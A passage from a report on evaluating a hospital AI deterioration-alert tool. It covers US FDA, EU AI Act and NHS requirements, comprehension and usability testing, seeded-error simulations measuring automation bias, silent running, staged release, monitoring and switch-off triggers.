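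The first criterion depends partly on how often staff take the readings. The FDA does not generally count routine vital signs taken at separate times as a pattern, but it gives software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration as an example of a device. In another of its examples, software that interprets daily blood tests to suggest intravenous fluids can fall outside the definition of a device. The ward's usual four-hourly observations fall between these two examples. But a red alert leads to hourly observations, so the tool could then be analysing a pattern in the patients it has flagged.

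Software meets the third criterion if it informs the clinician's choice, for example with a list of options. It fails if it gives a specific diagnostic output or a directive. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. This allowance applies only to software that meets the other three criteria, so the ward tool qualifies only if it meets the fourth.

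### Why the 24-hour window matters

One of the FDA's examples is close to the ward tool. The allowance covers software that predicts "future cardiovascular events" from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the agency intends to oversee. In their slides for an FDA briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that the 24-hour version fails the fourth criterion.

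The FDA's reason is that a clinician with an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It treats predictions of death after a lung transplant the same way. The allowance covers a 90-day or one-year estimate used for planning, but not a prediction of death in hospital that uses near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

The ward tool predicts events within 24 hours and sends alerts that a nurse is expected to answer at the bedside within 15 minutes. It is a device under the FDA's interpretation. The agency's list of devices also includes software that alerts staff to sepsis, so most of the tools described in earlier sections would probably count too.

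A supplier could not avoid this by deleting "by 14:00 tomorrow" from the screen, because the software would still support an urgent decision. Another device on the list predicts hospital admission for heart failure, and the FDA states no time window for it.

In January 2026, the FDA stopped considering urgency under the third criterion, but Faruq and Deoras point out that it still counts under the fourth. Suppliers may also misread this change as an exemption for urgent tools. A hospital should ask the supplier of any deterioration alert for its FDA authorisation, or for a written explanation of why it doesn't need one.

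### What the fourth criterion asks suppliers to tell users

For software that isn't urgent, the FDA recommends that the supplier provide four kinds of information:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, with instructions on how to obtain them and how good the data must be
- a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the algorithm, including the data they used and any groups in which its performance is untested or varies widely
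- relevant facts about the patient in question, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values

The first three can go in the label, but the last has to appear with the output. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the facts that matter most to the decision first, with the rest available as needed.

Urgency prevents the ward tool from meeting the fourth criterion, however good its label is, but the list is still a good minimum for the tool. Its screen already shows old and missing readings, and its label covers most of the rest. The label mainly lacks an explanation of the inputs. It should add, for example, that staff must count the breathing rate for a full minute while the patient is at rest.

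### The evidence for the FDA's view of automation bias

The FDA supports its account of automation bias with one footnote, to a 2004 paper by M. L. Cummings from an aerospace conference. That is weak support for a policy that affects software for urgent decisions throughout US health care, especially since researchers have now run experiments on automation bias in medicine.

Those experiments support part of the account. Clinicians and students follow wrong output and miss problems when a tool gives no prompt, although the size of the effect varies greatly. The FDA attaches its footnote to the claim that urgency makes this worse, but that claim has much less support because experiments on time pressure have given mixed results.

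The FDA's conclusion about urgent tools doesn't depend on the claim that haste makes clinicians more trusting, though. The legal test is whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and a clinician without enough time can't. The ward nurse has 15 minutes, which is enough time to measure a breathing rate again but not to assess whether the training data suit her patient.

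The evidence raises more doubt about the software the FDA leaves unregulated. The fourth criterion is based on the assumption that clinicians who have time and an explanation will rely on their own judgement. In the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had no patient waiting, but explanations did little to protect them from a biased model. Those explanations were heatmaps, and the plain-language information the FDA recommends might work better. The FDA says that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the criterion. Buyers should always ask for the results of such a test.

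### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts separate duties on the supplier (the "provider") and the hospital (the "deployer"). AI that is a medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs that assessment under EU device law, so a commercial version of the ward tool would probably be high-risk.

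Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that the hospital can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks, its performance in particular groups where appropriate, the input data it needs, its maintenance and the measures for human oversight. A provider that had completed a thorough model card would already have much of this information.

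Under Article 14, on human oversight, the provider must enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. In Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial, wrong advice still appeared to mislead physicians who had been trained in AI. A supplier that adds a warning about the bias to the instructions may satisfy an inspector without changing what clinicians do. The ward tool's line about the doubtful breathing rate is more likely to help because it gives the doctor something specific to check.

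Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If nurses have an override button but are afraid to use it, the hospital would have trouble showing that they have that authority.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, delayed the date these duties start to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly, so a hospital that buys a tool before that date should write the duties into its contract. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly. Suppliers should check the status of that proposal before they plan for 2028.

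### The UK's clinical safety standards

In England, two NHS standards cover the clinical safety of health software, in addition to the law on medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Both parties must appoint a clinical safety officer, who is a registered clinician trained in risk management. They must also keep a hazard log and write a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

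The hazard log suits the problems in this report because it covers how people use the software as well as whether it works. One entry for the ward tool might be "Nurse takes the absence of a flag as reassurance". The controls would be the warning at the top of the ward list and the question about whether the nurse is worried. The evidence would be the number of escalations before and after launch. The hospital needs its own log because the manufacturer can't know, for example, that only one doctor covers five wards at night.

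### What belongs on the screen, in the label and with the organisation

| Source | Screen | Label or instructions | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, fourth criterion (a checklist only for the ward tool) | Relevant facts about the patient, and missing or unexpected values | Intended use, inputs, methods, data and validation results | The developer tests usability where needed |
| US certification, until 28 December 2026 | The source attributes, or a way to reach them | 31 source attributes in plain language | The developer manages the tool's risks |
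| US certification, from that date | No source attributes required | Whatever the hospital's contract requires | The hospital arranges its own checks and monitoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Output that the hospital can interpret | Purpose, accuracy, risks, group performance, input data and maintenance | The provider supplies the instructions |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ways to disregard, override and stop the system | The measures for human oversight | The hospital assigns trained staff with authority to act |
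| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | Any control that the hazard log places there | Hazards that users need to know about | Manufacturer and hospital each have a safety officer, hazard log and safety case |

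## Test whether users understand and respond well

The ward tool's parts are now ready, but no clinician has used them together. This is the complete red alert that a nurse sees on her phone for the 71-year-old woman who has just walked back from physiotherapy:

> **RED ALERT: bed 12, woman, 71. Scored today at 14:00**
>
> **22% risk of intensive care or death by 14:00 tomorrow** (ward average 2%)
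>
> The breathing rate was 30 at 14:00, up from 16 at 10:00. If it were still 16, this score would be 2%.
>
> **Repeat the breathing rate and examine the patient by 14:15.** If the alert is still red, or you are worried, a doctor must examine her within the next 30 minutes.
>
> Also at 14:00: pulse 108, oxygen saturation 96% without extra oxygen, blood pressure 128/74, temperature 36.8. Blood tests from 06:00.
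>
> No antibiotics or fluids. No limits on treatment. Nurse worried at 14:00: no.
>
> About 20 in 100 patients flagged at this level go to intensive care or die within 24 hours of scoring, with usual ward care.
>
> **Change the plan** | **Second opinion** | **We disagree** | **Report a fault** | **About this tool**

Every line is there for a good reason, but the output is long for a phone, and some nurses will probably stop reading after the second line. Five tests, listed roughly in order of cost, can show whether that matters.

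| Test | Can detect | Can't detect |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension questions | Misread numbers, times and instructions | Whether anyone reads the alert on a busy shift |
| Usability sessions | Buttons people can't find and steps they skip | How often rare mistakes happen |
| Simulation with seeded errors | Whether people follow wrong output or reject right output | Slow changes, such as alert fatigue |
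| Silent running on live data | Late data, poor calibration, too many alerts | Anything staff do in response |
| Staged release | Missed handovers, workarounds, real response times | Small effects on deaths |

### Comprehension questions

The hospital shows the alert to nurses and doctors who had no part in designing it and asks them what it means. They should answer in their own words, because a list of options lets people guess. They should also answer before any training, since an agency nurse on her first night will have had none.

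| Question | Right answer | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is this patient to go to intensive care or die by 14:00 tomorrow? | 22%, or about 1 in 5 | 90% |
| Of 100 patients with a red alert, about how many will not have the event? | About 80 | 80% |
| What do you do first, and by when? | Repeat the breathing rate and examine her, by 14:15 | 95% |
| If morphine slowed her breathing to 16, would she be safer? | Not necessarily | 95% |
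| Another patient has no alert. Can his next observations wait longer than usual? | No | 95% |
| Another patient has "No score: risk unknown". Is his risk low? | Nobody knows | 95% |

Published pass marks for questions like these are hard to find, so the ones used here are judgements. They are highest where a wrong answer could directly harm a patient.

A bad screen can pass a small test. If 19 of 20 nurses answer a question correctly, they meet the 95% mark, but as many as 25% of nurses overall could still get it wrong. If 60 out of 60 answer correctly, the share who would get it wrong is probably below 6%. When a question fails, the designer should change the wording and test it on new people, because the first group has learned the answer.

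### Usability sessions and device standards

In a usability session, an observer watches one person at a time use the working software and doesn't help. A nurse might have to answer a red alert while a colleague interrupts her, find out when someone last measured the patient's breathing rate, and call the rapid response team against a doctor's wishes.

Eight people are enough to find common problems. If a button confuses 1 in 4 users, the chance that it confuses at least one of the eight is 90%. If it confuses 1 in 20, the chance is only 34%.

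The general international standard for usability testing of medical devices is IEC 62366-1. Emergo by UL (2023), a consultancy, says regulators strongly encourage but don't require "formative" tests, the early rounds that improve a design. It adds that devices rarely pass the final validation test without at least one such round. Emergo has an interest in recommending more testing, but the advice is sensible while wording is still easy to change.

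In the US, the supplier may have to send the results to the FDA. The FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a briefing for manufacturers, describes guidance that took effect on 1 August 2026. Under this guidance, the supplier lists every task a user performs and identifies the critical ones, roughly those where a mistake could cause serious harm. For the ward tool, these would include noticing the alert, repeating the reading and calling the doctor. A new device with critical tasks often needs a full report with validation results, although the supplier can argue that a simple, familiar interface doesn't need one.

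In one FDA example, a supplier improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the screen. The FDA asks only for a short statement that the change doesn't affect how people use the device. That may be reasonable for a small improvement, but a retrained ward tool could double the number of red alerts while the wording on the screen stays the same. The hospital should repeat its own tests after any change that noticeably alters the number or type of alerts.

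### A simulation with seeded errors

In a seeded-error test, clinicians assess simulated patients using a tool whose output is deliberately wrong in some cases. The test should never involve real patients.

The wrong outputs have to be mistakes the tool could really make, such as scores based on bad readings or scores for unsuitable patients. At least one should be a false low score, because a missing alert may mislead staff more than a false one. Karraz and Shahin suggest that a low score could lead staff to recheck vital signs less often, and testers can count those checks in a simulation.

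The hospital also has to decide beforehand what counts as following a wrong output. For the woman after physiotherapy, it means starting treatment or calling intensive care without repeating the observations. Repeating them doesn't count, even though the alert asked for it, because it is the correct response. For a man whose low score was calculated from a breathing rate taken six hours earlier, following the output means leaving him until the next routine round.

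Festor and colleagues offer a practical model for such a test. Specialists who did not take part checked that the cases were believable, and the first case always had safe advice so that physicians could get used to the room. Six cases fitted into 45 minutes, so testing 40 clinicians this way would take 30 hours of their time.

Suppose that 40 clinicians each judge six cases with the ward tool, whose output is wrong in two of them. They follow 24 of the 80 wrong outputs and reject 32 of the 160 right ones. A matched group of 40 judges the same cases without the tool. This group makes the same errors in 8 of the 80 judgments where the output would have been wrong, and decides wrongly in 48 of the other 160.

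| Output | Wrong decisions with the tool | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Right | 32 of 160 (20%) | 48 of 160 (30%) |
| All cases | 56 of 240 (23%) | 56 of 240 (23%) |

Wrong output raises the error rate by about 20 percentage points and right output lowers it by about 10. These effects cancel out in the bottom row only because a third of the test's outputs were wrong. If 5% were wrong on the ward and people behaved the same way, the tool would cause 10 extra wrong decisions in every 1,000 cases and prevent 95. It would be worth using unless each wrong decision it caused did more than nine times as much harm as each one it prevented. People may check less when errors are rare, though, so the tool could cause more than 10.

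A hospital needs both error rates because a designer can easily lower one while raising the other. Suppose a large warning, "This score may be wrong", halves the share of wrong outputs that clinicians follow, from 30% to 15%, but doubles the share of right outputs they reject, from 20% to 40%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first result and leave out the second. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the warning would prevent about 8 wrong decisions per 1,000 cases and cause 190.

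### Why 80 judgements are not 80 people

The 80 judgements about wrong output came from 40 clinicians, and a clinician who follows one wrong output may be more likely to follow the next. In the extreme case, 12 clinicians follow both and 28 follow neither. Each clinician's second judgement then adds no information about how often clinicians follow wrong output, and the effective sample size is 40.

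This makes the result less certain. If all 80 judgements were independent, the 95% interval for the 30% would be about 20–40%. In the extreme case, it would be 16–44%. For the 20-point difference between the groups, the interval widens from 8–32 points to 3–37. The right width is usually between these extremes, and an analyst can estimate it by bootstrapping if she resamples whole clinicians rather than single judgements.

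Festor and colleagues' statistical tests treated repeated judgements by the same physician as independent. This hardly matters for their main finding, because the difference between unsafe and safe advice is so large, but it would matter for a small difference between two screen designs.

The test cases are a sample, as the clinicians are. If all 40 clinicians see the same two errors, the hospital learns a lot about how they respond to those errors but little about how they would respond to others. It would do better to write eight cases with different errors and give each clinician two of them.

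### Measures of appropriate reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. It defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the ward test, users accepted 30% of wrong outputs and rejected 20% of correct ones.

Most of the studies used a protocol with several steps, in which people typically decide, see the advice and decide again. Researchers can then count who changed their mind. Suppose the ward test had used this protocol, and clinicians were right at first in 72 of the 80 cases with wrong output. If 16 of those 72 decisions then became wrong, the tool misled clinicians in 22% of the cases they had first got right. The equivalent measure for right output is the share of initially wrong decisions that clinicians correct.

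These measures are more precise, but asking people for a first decision may change how they use the tool, and the ward tool doesn't ask doctors for one. Comparing users with a separate group who don't have the tool avoids that problem. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested novices, so these measures have been used less with people who know the task well.

The overall agreement rate is as misleading as the overall dismissal rate. In the ward test, clinicians agreed with 24 of the 80 wrong outputs and 128 of the 160 right ones, or 152 of 240 (63%). A group that rejected all 80 wrong outputs and accepted 152 of the 160 right ones would have the same agreement rate, even though its judgments were nearly perfect.

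Trust questionnaires measure trust in the tool in general, but users have to decide about one output at a time. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they don't trust because they have to. An average trust score of 4 out of 5 is good only if the tool deserves that trust and staff can still recognise its mistakes. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people dislike the tool, because a designer can fix a problem such as "it always goes off during the drug round".

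### Silent running on live data

Silent running, in which the tool scores real patients but hides its output from staff, can reveal faults that past records don't show.

*The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. Its discrimination fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than guessing, when it ran silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. The developers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for this, discrimination was 0.85–0.91 in two further sets of silent data. A hospital that skipped the silent trial would have shown clinicians the uncorrected model's predictions.

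A review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, lists what to check in this phase: data availability and timeliness, calibration, performance in subgroups, missing values, and how often the model is given patients it can't handle. The ward tool should also run its alert rules silently. The hospital can then count the messages each nurse would have received and find alerts that would have arrived after the doctor had acted.

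Hospitals can use the results directly in their safety documents. An NHS project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hid its AI's output from clinicians, reviewed it afterwards, and used the findings to choose settings and prepare the DCB0160 safety case. Reviewing output afterwards also keeps analysts from seeing a very high score while the patient is still on the ward, when it would be hard to justify not telling anyone. If a hospital lets anyone watch live scores, it should decide in advance whom that person must call about a very high one.

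A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a tool, and researchers often don't use one to prepare for studying that response. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations, which overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as discrimination and predictive value. Relatively few discussed how people would use the tool. The ward tool's silent period should record how quickly staff respond to sick patients, as well as the count of escalations among unflagged patients proposed earlier, because this baseline can't be collected once staff can see the alerts.

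### Staged release

The first live use should be small. The ward tool could start on two wards on weekdays, add nights once the daytime response works, and then move to other wards in random order. Random order makes later comparisons fairer, because wards with keen staff would otherwise go first.

Two 30-bed wards would produce about 100 red alerts in four weeks of continuous use, and about 34 patients would have the event. That would be enough to discover, for example, that nobody answers alerts during the evening handover, but far too few to show a reduction in deaths.

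DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting the early, small-scale use of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) developed it with 151 experts and present it in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. Its items include how users departed from the planned procedure, when and why they disagreed with the tool, what errors occurred, and how users' performance changed with experience. Because the checklist only specifies what to report, a badly designed study can still complete every item.

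The group also treats clinicians, as well as patients, as participants in the study, because clinicians' experience affects the result. It accepts changes to the tool during early testing if researchers make them safely and report them, but changes in the middle of a comparative trial can make the result impossible to interpret. The group left out an item on users' trust because there was no accepted way to measure it. It wants human factors work to continue after launch, since even good testing beforehand won't find every problem.

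### Monitoring after release

| Measure | What to count | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Minutes from a red alert to repeat observations | Long delays that an average hides |
| Dismissed true alerts | Flagged patients who had the event before anyone had examined or treated them | Patients already getting the right care |
| Override reasons | Each reason, with what happened to the patients | Reasons that staff pick at random |
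| Missed events | Patients who had the event without a red or amber flag | Patients the tool refused to score |
| Differences | All of these by ward, shift and patient group | Gaps due to small numbers |

Suppose nurses answer 90 of 100 red alerts in 5 minutes and the other 10 in two hours. The median response time of 5 minutes looks excellent and the mean of 16.5 minutes looks like a slight delay, but neither shows that ten patients waited two hours. The hospital should report the share of alerts answered within 15 minutes and review each slower response. If most of the ten patients were on one ward at night, or spoke little English, the solution may have nothing to do with the software.

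One month of data is too little to compare wards reliably. A 30-bed ward would have about 18 events a month. Even if the tool's sensitivity is still 60%, it has a 13% chance of flagging fewer than half of them. With ten such wards, at least one would fall below half in about three months out of four. A monthly result below half for all ten wards combined would happen by chance well under 1% of the time, so it justifies an immediate investigation.

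Hospitals have few published examples to follow. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and plans for retiring models, but limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire them in practice.

### How successful alerts spoil the accuracy figures

As described earlier, an accurate tool looks worse when staff prevent the events it predicts. Alerts can also make a tool look better than it is. The table applies both effects to the 1,000 patients at the higher threshold, where the tool flags 61, and the model is equally good in every row.

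| | Events in flagged patients | Events in unflagged patients | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | 12 | 8 | 20% | 60% |
| Staff prevent 4 events | 8 | 8 | 13% | 50% |
| Alerts prompt 4 extra transfers to intensive care | 16 | 8 | 26% | 67% |
| Both | 12 | 8 | 20% | 60% |

In the third row, the tool looks better because doctors transferred patients they would otherwise have kept on the ward, and each transfer counts as a correct prediction. In the fourth, nothing appears to have changed since the silent period.

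No single correction solves this, but a few checks help. Deaths should appear separately from transfers, because an alert can more easily lead to a transfer than to a death. The share of patients who are high-risk at their first score, before any alert has affected their care, can reveal a change in the patients or the data. Calibration is also less distorted among patients without a flag, because no alert has prompted treatment. If some wards are still running the tool silently, they provide the best comparison.

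A hospital could also withhold alerts at random from some patients close to the threshold, for whom it is least clear that an alert helps. This would show clearly whether alerts help these patients, but it is an experiment on patients and needs ethical approval.

### When to change the tool or switch it off

The hospital should agree on its triggers before launch, because afterwards the people who chose the tool will find it easier to explain away a month of poor results. The numbers below are starting points.

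| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| Scores appear beside the wrong patient, or the record system changes how it stores a reading | Switch off everywhere at once |
| A patient comes to serious harm after staff followed wrong output or a false low score | Review within a day. Switch off if the same fault could affect others |
| The tool flags fewer than half of all events across the hospital in a month | Investigate within a week. Switch off if the model or its data are at fault |
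| Staff escalate far fewer unflagged patients than during silent running | Change the wording and measure again. Switch off if the number doesn't recover |
| The tool misses many more events in one patient group | Recalibrate for that group or stop scoring it |
| Staff answer fewer than 80% of red alerts within 15 minutes | Add staff, change the recipient or raise the threshold |
| Nobody acts on more than 1 in 10 true alerts in a quarter | Review each case, starting with workload and handovers |

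The safety lead and, at night, the site's senior nurse can each switch the tool off without waiting for a committee or the supplier. Staff then go back to NEWS2. The hospital should rehearse the switch back before launch and at least once a year after that, because staff may lose the habit of looking for sick patients without the tool.

Someone has to decide which tests to repeat before the tool goes back on. If the screen has a new sentence, users need to answer the comprehension questions again. A retrained model needs another period of silent running, and it also needs a new seeded-error test if retraining changed the kind of mistakes the tool makes.
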